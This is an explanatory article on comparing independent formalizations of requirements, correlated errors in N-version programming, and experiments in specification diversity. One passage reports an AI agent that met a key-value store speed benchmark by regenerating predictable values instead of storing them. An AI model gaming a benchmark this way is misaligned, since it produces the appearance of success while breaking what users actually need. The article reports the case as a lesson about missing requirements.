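# Shared misunderstandings among independent formalizations of one requirement

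## What comparing two formalizations can and cannot show

Formal verification means proving, with arguments a machine can check, that a system behaves as its specification demands. The specification must be written in a language with exact meaning, usually some form of logic. Most systems, however, start from requirements, which are statements in ordinary language of what the system must do or must never do. A formalization is a translation of a requirement into the exact language, and a formalizer is the person, team or AI model that writes it. A requirement in ordinary language can often be read in several definite ways. Each formalization fixes one reading, which may differ from the intended reading, the one the requirement's author had in mind.

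One precaution is to give the requirement to two or more formalizers who do not communicate, and to compare what they write. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can do the comparison. If the formalizations differ in meaning, at least one departs from the intended reading. Matching formalizations can still all be wrong, because people can misread a sentence in the same way.

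### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that should return the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an empty list meets both conditions whatever the input lists contain, so a verifier would accept a function that always returns an empty list, and the proof would be sound. The repair added a requirement that every shared element appear in the result.

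Guaranteed-safe AI has the same dependence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines this family of approaches by three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails, relative to the world model. The verifier does not detect a misreading in the specification itself. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that good specifications are hard to write ("harm", for instance, has disputed edge cases), and they suggest, among other aids, having AI systems generate cases where two candidate specifications differ.

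A proof of safety leaves two questions. The first is whether the system satisfies the formalization. Both are mathematical objects, and tools can settle the question for finite systems and suitably restricted logics, although they sometimes run out of time on large systems. The second is whether the formalization, a mathematical object, matches the intended reading, which is in a person's head. In *FCP*, a proposal for checking AI-written designs and code against the original request, Shashank (2026) calls the match between system and formalization "conformance" and the match between formalization and prose "fidelity". No procedure decides fidelity. Shashank uses "false assurance" for the result when a checking process certifies a requirement although the system violates the intended reading.

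A better definition of when a formula matches a sentence may not close the gap. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) works towards a mechanical definition, but only as an approximation, and warns that an ambiguous sentence may have no single formal counterpart. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) allows an exception for tightly bounded cases. If the only requirement for an 8-bit adder is that it output the sum of its inputs modulo 256, the formula can state that requirement completely. Once somebody also cares about power consumption or timing, the formula no longer states everything they want.

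Fidelity can at least be refuted, because a formalization is wrong if it allows even one concrete behaviour that the author finds unacceptable. Checking concrete behaviours with the author is also practical since, as Krentsel and colleagues note, people can often judge a concrete behaviour more readily than they can state the general rule. Lahiri reports some evidence for this from a study of 15 professional developers. They used a tool that finds inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and has the user choose the correct output. The developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with the tool as without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method applies directly to formalizations.

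### One requirement, two readings

Take the requirement "Access is granted only if the badge is valid and the door is closed or an administrator is present". Write g for "the system grants access", v for "the badge is valid", c for "the door is closed" and a for "an administrator is present". One formalizer takes the valid badge to be necessary in every case:

whenever g holds, v AND (c OR a) holds.

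Another takes the administrator's presence to be sufficient without a badge:

whenever g holds, (v AND c) OR a holds.

These are the badge-always reading and the override reading. The equivalence check sends the solver two queries, one for each direction. Hall and Eiers (2026) use the same pair of queries in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* to compare formalizations of medical-device requirements. Both readings permit anything when the system refuses access, so they can differ only when g is true.

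The query in one direction asks for a grant of access that the badge-always reading allows and the override reading forbids:

g AND [v AND (c OR a)] AND NOT [(v AND c) OR a].

The last bracket is false only if a is false and v and c are not both true. But if a is false, the middle bracket requires both v and c to be true. No values make the formula true, so it is unsatisfiable, and the override reading therefore allows everything the badge-always reading allows.

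The query in the other direction exchanges the readings:

g AND [(v AND c) OR a] AND NOT [v AND (c OR a)].

If v is false and a is true, the middle bracket is true because an administrator is present, the last bracket is false because the badge is invalid, and c can take either value. The formula is therefore satisfiable, and the solver returns an assignment in which the badge is invalid, an administrator is present and access is granted. This is a distinguishing example, a concrete behaviour that one formalization allows and the other forbids. The two readings differ on only two of the eight combinations of v, c and a, those with an invalid badge and an administrator in the room. The solver cannot determine whether somebody with an invalid badge may get in because an administrator is standing there, but the author can answer that question without using logic.

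If both queries come back unsatisfiable, the formalizations allow exactly the same behaviours, however different they look. If the solver stops without deciding a query, Shashank rightly does not count that as agreement. For formulas of this sort the check covers every case, which testing on samples could not do for a large system.

Even an exhaustive check cannot test the vocabulary and background assumptions that the two formalizations share. Both formalizers wrote v, but if one thinks "valid" means "not expired" and the other thinks it means "not expired and not revoked", their matching formulas have different meanings. A common vocabulary is hard to avoid because a solver cannot compare the formulas without one. Hall and Eiers, for example, supply the same list of variables in every prompt to their language model. They also add to both queries a set of facts assumed to hold everywhere,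 such as that flow rates are never negative. If the corresponding list for the door included "an administrator is present only when the badge is valid", the solver would rule out the distinguishing example and find the two readings equivalent. That result is correct if the assumption is true, but a false assumption would hide a real disagreement.

### The outcome that escapes

Suppose that the author of the requirement meant the badge-always reading. Two formalizers can then produce four outcomes.

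| Outcome | What the formalizers wrote | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Badge-always, twice | Equivalent |
| One wrong | Badge-always and override | Distinguishing example |
| Both wrong, differently | Override, and "badge valid and exactly one of: door closed, administrator present" | Distinguishing example |
| Both wrong, identically | Override, twice | Equivalent |

The check misses a mistake only when both formalizers make the same one. The solver's output is then the same as when both are right, so the proof will still succeed for a door that opens for anyone with an invalid badge while an administrator is nearby. Two mistakes are the same here if the resulting formalizations allow the same behaviours, even if their formulas look quite different.

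The table simplifies the outcome with two different mistakes. A distinguishing example shows that at least one formalization is wrong, but the author's verdict on it can rule out one without showing that the other is correct. For example, the solver might return the case of a valid badge, a closed door and an administrator present, which the override reading allows and the "exactly one" reading forbids. The author says that access is fine in this case, which eliminates the "exactly one" reading but leaves the override reading, which is also wrong. If the solver had instead returned an invalid badge with an administrator present, the author's answer would have eliminated the override reading and left the "exactly one" reading.

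How often will an agreed formalization be wrong? A simple calculation gives the shape of the answer. Let each formalizer err with probability p, suppose there is only one wrong reading to fall into, and let r be the probability that the second formalizer errs given that the first has. Then:

- both are wrong with probability pr;
- at least one is wrong with probability 2p − pr, so both are right with probability 1 − 2p + pr;
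- they agree, rightly or wrongly, with probability 1 − 2p + 2pr.

The chance that an agreed formalization is wrong is therefore

pr / (1 − 2p + 2pr).

This example uses an illustrative value of p = 0.2. If the errors are statistically independent, meaning that one formalizer's error does not change the probability of the other's, then r is also 0.2 and the result is 0.04 / 0.68, or 5.9%. This is less than a third of the risk with a single formalizer. At r = 0.6 the result is 14.3%. At r = 1 it is 20%, the same as the error rate of one formalizer alone, so the agreement provides no information.

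The assumption that there is only one wrong reading is pessimistic if errors are independent. With four equally tempting wrong readings, independent formalizers would seldom choose the same one, and the 5.9% figure would fall to about 1.5%. The assumption is less pessimistic if one misreading is much more tempting than the rest, which seems to be the case to worry about.

The rate of disagreement alone does not determine r. In this model, two formalizers disagree with probability 2p(1 − r), which is 16% when p = 0.2 and r = 0.6. Two independent formalizers who each err about 8.8% of the time also disagree on 16% of requirements. When the formalizers agree, they are wrong 14.3% of the time in the first pair and less than 1% of the time in the second. Telling the pairs apart requires knowing the intended reading, which is why experiments in this area use a reference or "gold" reading as a stand-in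 for it.

### Working separately and failing independently

Engineers met this problem earlier in N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run on the same inputs, and a comparison or majority vote selects the output. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* explains that the method assumes bugs in separately written programs are statistically uncorrelated. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson contradicted this assumption in 1986. A coincident failure occurs when two versions fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. The versions usually share one specification and so inherit any misreading it contains. But *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the mathematics by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), notes that the separate work can also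 start a step earlier, with different formal specifications written from the same informal requirements.

Early advocates used "independent" mainly to mean that the teams did not talk to each other. Statistical independence is a claim about failures, and it does not follow from the silence of the teams. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a model of why. In the version that Littlewood and colleagues present, each input has a difficulty, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen program will fail on it. For any given input, two separately written programs do fail independently. But difficulty varies from input to input, and for an input chosen at random the probability that both programs fail is

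(average difficulty)² + (variance of difficulty).

Multiplying the two failure probabilities together gives the squared average. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. One program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program failed too.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a contrived example of five inputs and four possible programs. No program fails on the input that accounts for 99% of use. The other inputs are rare, and on the hardest of them a randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.7. Across all use, a random program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability of about 0.00003, but the actual probability is 0.0037, roughly a hundred times higher. A pair of programs is still more reliable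 than one, but by much less than independence would suggest.

The same model applies to formalizations if requirements take the place of inputs. Suppose that one requirement in three misleads 60% of formalizers and that the other two mislead nobody. The average error rate is then 0.2. Two formalizers who work separately will both err on 12% of all requirements (a third of 0.6 × 0.6), so r is 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6, and the chance that an agreed formalization is wrong is the 14.3% calculated above. Adding a third formalizer lowers that chance only to 9.5% when all three agree, whereas three statistically independent formalizers with the same error rate would be wrong 1.5% of the time when they agreed.

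In this model, "difficulty" means only a probability of failure, and the model does not specify where that probability comes from. For formalizations, it could have at least three sources.

One source of shared misunderstanding is the text itself, which may be ambiguous, suggest the wrong reading, or leave out what the author thought too obvious to write. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. It achieved a sixfold gain by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. The requirements had never stated that a store must keep the values it receives. However many careful people had formalized those requirements, they would probably all have left out the same condition. Krentsel and colleagues also point out that adding reviewers who work from the same documents may get a program checked more thoroughly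 without adding any evidence that the documents capture what people want.

Another possible explanation is the readers' common background. Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so two programmers who apply that rule to the badge requirement will both arrive at the override reading, whatever the author meant. According to Hall and Eiers, a language model resolves an ambiguity by defaulting to the reading that was most common in its training data. Separate runs of one model share those data, and different models may share much of them, so isolating AI formalizers from each other gives limited protection. Shashank records three tasks in which two isolated formalizers agreed on a wrong reading.

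Lastly, the subject matter itself may be hard. People of every background have trouble with boundary values, timing and interactions between several rules, even where the wording is clear.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the wording causes the error, the same readers should stop making it when the text is reworded. If the readers' background causes it, readers with different training should make different mistakes on the same text. If the difficulty of the subject causes it, errors should cluster in the same places regardless of who reads the text or how it is worded. The wrong answers may still differ, and when they do, the equivalence check will catch them.

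The remedy also depends on the cause of the shared misunderstanding. Littlewood and Miller's extension of the Eckhardt and Lee model, which Littlewood and colleagues also review, lets the two versions come from deliberately different methods. If what is hard under one method tends to be easy under the other, the versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is a reason to choose formalizers who differ in training and notation, rather than only separating them. Such differences help little when the requirement omits something, because a change of notation doesn't supply the missing information. Asking the requirement's author is more useful then, and strict separation can make that harder. Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 aircraft partly because they would have restricted communication between software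 engineers and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

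## Twenty-seven programmers and one missile-launch specification

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an experiment in which 27 students each wrote the same program from one specification. Two or more of the programs failed on the same input about ten times as often as would be expected if they failed independently. The experiment is the best-known evidence that programs written separately still tend to fail on the same inputs. It also helps to show where shared errors come from, because the experimenters took unusual care to remove the most obvious source, a badly worded specification.

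### The task and the tests

The program decides whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. Its input is a set of 2 to 100 points in a plane, representing radar echoes, and the specification lists fifteen launch conditions. One condition holds if some three consecutive points do not fit inside or on a circle of a given radius. Another holds if some three consecutive points form a triangle larger than a given area. A matrix specifies which pairs of conditions to join with "and" or "or", and further inputs select which results count for a particular launch decision. For each input, the program must output its intermediate results and its decision, a total of 241 true-or-false values.

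A group at the Research Triangle Institute had already used this problem in an experiment and had run into unexpected ambiguities, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification with those in mind. (In 2026, researchers gave the same problem to AI coding agents.) The rewritten specification settles many cases that readers might otherwise decide differently. For example, it assigns the point (0, 0), which lies on the border of all four quadrants, to the first. The glossary correctly states that a programmer can measure an angle either clockwise or anticlockwise. The condition requires the angle to be less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, for some tolerance ε. Measuring in the other direction turns an angle α into 2π − α, which only swaps the two halves of the condition, so an equivalence check on the two readings would find no difference.

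Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They worked alone, for about 48 hours on average, and could consult reference books but not each other. They sent their questions by e-mail, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, Knight and Leveson sent the answer to everyone. Each student also received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program because a common set could have filtered out the same faults from every program.

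They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, "gold" program, which had already been through several million test cases. A version failed on an input if it crashed or differed from the gold program in any of the 241 values. The gold program stood in for the intended reading. Knight and Leveson point out that researchers in two earlier experiments assumed two versions were correct whenever they agreed, and so might have missed any error common to both.

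### What they counted

The programs were reliable. On average, a version failed on 702 inputs in a million, and six versions never failed. Even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs, though it accounted for about half of all the failures.

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three on 343 and four on 242. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed.

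To work out how many such inputs independence would predict, let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure rates of the versions. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With Knight and Leveson's published failure rates, it comes to about 0.000127, or 127 inputs in a million. The standard deviation of that count is about 11, so the observed 1,255 is some 100 standard deviations above the expected number. Knight and Leveson report a test statistic of 100.51, and a value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

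The number of joint failures varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Version 9, also from Virginia, failed 53 times but shared only two of those failures with any version from Irvine.

The counts also give an estimate of r, the probability that a second version fails given that the first has. Averaged over all pairs, r is about 1.8%, whereas an average version fails on 0.07% of random inputs. A second version was therefore 26 times as likely to fail when the first had failed, but it still gave the right answer in 98% of those cases.

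r is probably higher among people formalizing requirements than among these programmers, because formalizers usually have only the text to go by. The programmers could also learn something about the intended reading from the sample outputs, and the acceptance test removed gross errors. A fault that shows on 5% of random inputs has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of going undetected across 200 of them.

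### Geometry rather than wording

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and roughly half of them involved two or more programs. They describe two of the shared faults in some detail.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, but the specification required programs to compare numbers to six significant digits. At that precision, an angle of 179.97 degrees is different from 180 degrees, but its cosine, −0.99999986, is indistinguishable from −1. The other shared fault was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer did this by checking whether the angle at one of the points was 0 degrees, forgetting that it is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two.

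Based on a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from ambiguous wording. They attributed the cosine fault to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault to a lack of understanding of geometry. The history of the specification makes their view plausible.

A less polished specification gave a different result in the KFK experiment, which had three versions of a program for shutting down a nuclear reactor. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson's zero therefore doesn't indicate how often wording misleads people in general, though it does show that shared errors can persist when the wording is not to blame.

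Not all of these errors would also occur in a formalization. A formalizer who works in exact real arithmetic can replace angles by cosines without changing the meaning. But a formalizer who forgot the 180-degree case would write a wrong formula, and two who both forgot it could easily agree.

The same mistake did not always make programs fail together. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version that contained it, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the surrounding algorithms differed. A comparison over all inputs would have shown that those two programs differed, even though their programmers had made the same mistake. Formalizations of a single sentence are much shorter than these programs, so they contain less surrounding material that could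 make a shared mistake produce different results.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the faults. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were simply harder than others. In other cases apparently different errors produced correlated failures, because certain special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. The programmers' experience fits this, since they gave strikingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

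Bishop gives another reason why unrelated errors can show up on the same inputs. Most of the launch conditions ask whether at least one set of points has some property. A program that wrongly rejects one set still gets the right answer if another set qualifies, so its error is visible only when no other set does. Those inputs are the same for every program. Suppose two versions make unrelated internal errors at a rate e, and these errors are visible on only a tenth of inputs. Each version then fails at a rate of 0.1e, and independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.01e². But both versions can fail together only on that same tenth of inputs, so the true rate is 0.1e², ten times higher. Bishop thinks the joint failure rate in the launch problem could be ten to a hundred times higher than independence predicts, and that the problem may be close to a worst case for this effect.

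A solver can still find an error masked in this way, because it searches for inputs on which nothing hides the difference. It can also find errors that testing misses because they affect very few inputs. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) maps the regions in which two of the launch programs' faults caused failures. A grid with steps of 0.2 was fine enough to map one region, but the other needed steps of 0.000001. Some of the dependence that Knight and Leveson measured therefore has no counterpart in an equivalence check.

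### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph denied that the experiment was a fair trial of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them, in places with obvious irritation, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics mainly complained that the students had worked too casually. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. He and Lyu pointed out that the programming was a class project and that the specification was six pages long, against 64 pages in their own experiment with six programming languages. Joseph considered 200 acceptance cases far too few. The critics also claimed to have obtained a different result in the six-language experiment, where only one pair of faults was identical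 among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered the charge of poor quality with failure rates. Their average was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in Kelly's earlier experiment, although they conceded that Kelly might have deliberately chosen difficult inputs. They explained that the acceptance test was only an entry requirement for the experiment, and that the students had already tested their own programs. They had kept the specification short and left out algorithms so that the programs could differ. The 64-page specification, by contrast, contained detailed design information, which they thought left its programmers little room for diversity. Experience did not seem to prevent correlated failures either. One participant at Irvine had more than ten years of professional experience, but wrote a program that had failures that correlated with those of a Virginia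 student who had none.

Their most important point was that the critics had never tested independence. Avizienis and Lyu had counted identical faults, but faults that look unrelated can still make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included Kelly did run the statistical test, on 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson clearly had the better argument about independence. Their critics had a stronger case when they said that the development process matters. Bishop reports that a later flight-control experiment, which used a revised version of Avizienis's rules and much heavier acceptance testing, found no specification-related faults after acceptance. He attributes its better reliability largely to programs having fewer faults in common. Better practice can reduce the number of shared errors without making the remaining ones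 independent. Brilliant and colleagues also doubted that minor changes in the development environment would do much to prevent correlated failures.

### A model of shared difficulty

Inputs vary in difficulty, and this had already given a theoretical reason to expect this result. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) derives the effect of this variation. The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it.

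Two separately written programs both fail on a given input x with probability θ(x)². For an input chosen at random, the probability that both fail is the average of this quantity over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

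Suppose θ is 0.3 on 1% of inputs and 0 everywhere else. The average failure rate is 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together at a rate of 0.003² = 0.000009. The actual rate is 0.3² × 0.01 = 0.0009, a hundred times as high. The difference, 0.000891, is the variance of θ.

Eckhardt and Lee compare the situation to tossing two coins under varying conditions. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under the other with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 rather than 0.25. The coins do not affect each other, but they share the conditions, just as the two programs share the input.

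Failures can be rare and still be far from independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculate an example in which no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail and the average failure rate is 0.0002. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In their model, achieving that reliability takes seventeen versions.

The launch programs fit this picture. E[θ²], estimated from their joint failures, is about 0.000013, while the square of the average failure rate is about 0.0000005, so nearly all of the joint failures come from the variance term. But the formula describes an average over pairs, and any particular pair may do much better or worse. Versions 9 and 20, for example, never failed together, which is consistent with the model.

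### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions from two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The same reasoning gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if different inputs do. Suppose each method has a difficulty of 0.3 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the 1% is the same for both methods, the joint failure rate is 0.0009, as before. If the two sets do not overlap, the joint failure rate is zero and the covariance is −0.000009.

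The straight-line fault shows how a change of method could help. A programmer who looks at the angle has to remember two cases, 0 and 180 degrees. Another programmer might calculate the triangle's area from the coordinates of its corners and check whether it is zero. That test covers every arrangement of points on a line, so the 180-degree case doesn't need a separate check.

A mixed pair can't do worse than the average of the two unmixed ones. The square (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] is at most half of E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]. If the two unmixed pairs do equally well, the mixed pair is therefore at least as safe as either. How much safer it is must be determined empirically. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the covariance is probably not negative in practice.

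Negative dependence does occur between individual faults. Bishop describes two programs with faults in similar functions, where one function always erred by returning 1 and the other by returning 0. They could never both be wrong on the same input, because each input has only one incorrect value. Two formalizers would be in this position if one tended to write overly strict conditions and the other overly permissive ones. An equivalence check would expose every error either made.

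### From inputs to requirements

With requirements in place of inputs, θ(x) is the proportion of formalizers who would misread requirement x. Suppose a document has 1,000 requirements, and 30% of formalizers would misread each of ten of them, while nobody would misread the others. One formalizer will misread three requirements on average. If two formalizers work separately, exactly one of them will misread an average of 4.2 requirements, which the equivalence check will flag. Both will misread an average of 0.9, compared with 0.009 if their errors were independent.

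Here r is 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if only one requirement in the document were misleading. Removing most of the misleading requirements reduces the number of errors, but the second formalizer will still repeat the same proportion of the first one's errors unless the remaining requirements also become less misleading.

An important limit of using the model this way is that it counts all joint errors, whereas an equivalence check misses only identical ones. Eckhardt and Lee deliberately counted both identical and different errors because they had in mind systems such as flight controls, which must produce a correct output immediately and have no time to investigate a disagreement. Joseph had objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment on the grounds that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that produces no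 result when one is required has also failed. They were right about aircraft, but people formalizing a requirement have time to investigate a disagreement, and they can use it to decide what to ask the requirement's author.

To account for this, suppose that a requirement x has several wrong readings, and let θₖ(x) be the probability that a formalizer chooses wrong reading k. These probabilities add up to θ(x). Two formalizers choose the same wrong reading with probability θ₁(x)² + θ₂(x)² + …, so the average of this sum over all requirements is the probability that the check misses an error. This average is at most E[θ²], and it equals E[θ²] only when each requirement has a single wrong reading that people choose. If the misled formalizers in the example divide evenly between two wrong readings, the expected number of missed errors falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

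The joint failures of the launch programs therefore give an upper limit on the errors that comparison would have missed, and the true number may be much lower. Jeffrey Voas and his co-authors addressed the separate problem of which parts of a specification are most likely to produce identical errors. They simulated mistakes and misreadings in a specification to find the places where a slight misinterpretation would make several versions fail identically.

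Eckhardt and Lee's model also gives a reason not to settle disagreements by majority vote. If more than half of all programmers fail on some input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it. If a requirement leads 60% of formalizers to the same wrong reading, the majority will be wrong with probability 0.648 among three formalizers and 0.683 among five, approaching 1 as the group grows. The probability that all of them are wrong falls from 0.216 with three to 0.078 with five. Extra formalizers are therefore useful for such a requirement only if a single dissenter is enough to send the question back to its author.

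### Correlated versions can still be worth having

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that people had drawn too negative a conclusion from results like Knight and Leveson's. Versions with correlated failures can still be worth having, because the practical alternative is one good version rather than several independent ones.

Knight and Leveson's own counts illustrate his point. An average launch program failed on 702 inputs in a million. A majority vote among three programs chosen at random would have failed on about 37. That is well above the roughly one failure expected if the programs failed independently, but it still makes the vote 19 times as reliable as a single program. Anyone who prefers a single version has to explain how spending the cost of two more versions on the first would improve it by a comparable amount.

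*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* accepts that extra versions improve reliability but considers the improvement too small to justify the cost when other forms of fault tolerance are available. N-version programming would not have been Knight and Leveson's first choice, but they did not say that nobody should use it. They objected to relying on it for the extreme reliability that aircraft need, and complained that almost no experiment had compared it with spending the same money on testing or formal verification. The size of the gain is also uncertain. For the NASA programs, Bishop reports that using three versions instead of one cut the failure rate by a factor of only four, while the rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of 30.

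Hatton's argument seems stronger for formalizations than for programs, since translating a sentence a second time takes much less work than writing a second flight-control system. If there is only one possible wrong reading, the second translation reduces the proportion of unnoticed misreadings from p to pr. The reduction would be by a factor of more than 50 at the launch programs' r of 1.8%, about three at r = 0.3, and less than two at r = 0.6.

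None of this helps if the specification is wrong. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on diverse software may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification", and suggests that designers introduce diversity at a higher level, for instance by protecting a plant with systems that work on different principles. All 27 launch programs and the gold program were based on the same specification. If it had been wrong, the programs could have agreed on all million inputs and still have launched the interceptor at the wrong time. Some experimenters therefore started the separate work a step earlier, by writing more than one version of the specification.

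## Experiments that wrote the specification more than once

Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues (1981) made the earliest known attempt to write a specification more than once and compare the results, in *Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process Control Software*. They independently developed two formal specifications for a pilot program with features typical of nuclear power plant safety software, and compared them before anyone wrote a program.

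The group checked the specifications against the functional requirements and for internal consistency. They also compared the two by symbolic execution, which means running a specification on symbols instead of particular numbers. Each path through a specification gives a condition on the inputs and an expression for the output. The specifications disagree on any input for which their outputs differ. Suppose a reactor must shut down when its power p reaches a setpoint s. If one specification uses p ≥ s and the other uses p > s, they disagree only when the first condition holds and the second does not, which is when p = s.

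The comparison exposed faults in the specifications, and the group fixed them before writing two separate programs. Only the check against the functional requirements could have caught a misreading common to both specifications, and only if whoever did that check read the requirements correctly.

### One author, three notations

John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA reported a larger experiment in 1983. Programmers wrote 18 versions of a program from specifications in three languages: OBJ, a formal algebraic notation; PDL, a language for outlining program designs; and English. According to Knight and Leveson, the PDL specification was 73 pages long, even though the programs averaged about 300 lines, because it contained design information as well as requirements.

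On 100 test inputs, an average program failed 27% of the time and a group of three failed 20% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed with probability

3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³ = 0.18.

On these figures, three programs were hardly better than one mainly because each failed so often. Nobody tested the failures for independence, and the failure rates don't show whether the three notations led to different misreadings.

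The experiment has a more basic weakness as a test of separate specifications, because the same person wrote all three, in OBJ, PDL and English. If that person misunderstood the original requirements, all three specifications could contain the same mistake, and no comparison of the 18 programs would reveal it.

Yoo and Seong (1998), in *Experimental Analysis of Specification Language Impact on NPP Software Diversity*, also relied on a single author, but they list every error they found, so readers can see who shared which mistakes. Their program came from the protection system of a Korean nuclear power plant. It calculates a power limit from temperatures, pressure, pump speeds and neutron flux, and shuts the reactor down when power reaches it. One author specified the program in English, in SCR (a notation based on tables of conditions and events) and in coloured Petri nets (diagrams in which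 tokens move between states), then checked the two formal specifications exhaustively against the English one.

Twelve computer science students wrote the programs, four from each specification. They could not talk to each other. A supervisor answered questions about the syntax and meaning of the formal languages but not about the requirements, and the English group could not ask any questions. Yoo and Seong then inspected the code by hand against a list of 59 checkpoints.

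Ten errors occurred in more than one program. The table counts a shared error once for every pair of programmers who both made it.

| Specifications the pair worked from | Number of pairs | Shared errors | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both English | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Both Petri nets | 6 | 7 | 1.2 |
| One English, one Petri nets | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| One or both SCR | 38 | 0 | 0 |

Everything in the English row comes from three errors, each made by three of the four students who worked from the English text. The errors were failing to initialize a variable, failing to update some stored temperature values, and omitting the limit calculation for one of the possible cases. Yoo and Seong attribute all three to ambiguity in the text, and none of the eight students with a formal specification made any of them.

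The Petri net readers had trouble with a different part of the program, the storage of recent temperature readings. The program keeps the last few readings in a row of slots. At each step it should move them all one slot along and then put the new reading in the first slot. Three of the four Petri net readers put the new reading in first, which overwrote the previous one before the program could move it. They had misunderstood the order in which the diagram's transitions take effect, which readers of the English version did not have to work out.

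This is fairly direct evidence that people who read the same text make the same mistakes, but the experiment was very small. One English reader made 18 of that group's 30 errors, and Yoo and Seong admit that they judged the origins of the shared errors somewhat subjectively. Still, it is hard to attribute the pattern to the subject matter alone, because everyone programmed the same function.

On each of the three English ambiguities, three of the four readers made the same mistake, so all three pairs of readers who agreed were wrong. A majority vote would have adopted the mistake each time, whereas sending every disagreement back to the author would have caught all three. Across all 30 errors in the English group, the chance that another given reader had made the same error was 20%.

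SCR had the best result, with eight errors in total and none shared. But Yoo and Seong describe the SCR specification as nearly the finished program, with no room for misinterpretation. Whoever wrote its tables had already interpreted the requirement. If that person had misread it, all four SCR programmers would probably have reproduced the misreading, and the inspection would have recorded no error. A precise notation prevents misreadings by the people who use the specification, so the writer's own reading of the requirement matters more.

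Kelly later returned to the subject in McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992), *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, which examined nine versions of a communication protocol. The study was motivated by evidence that the syntax and semantics of a formal specification language can greatly affect the resulting program.

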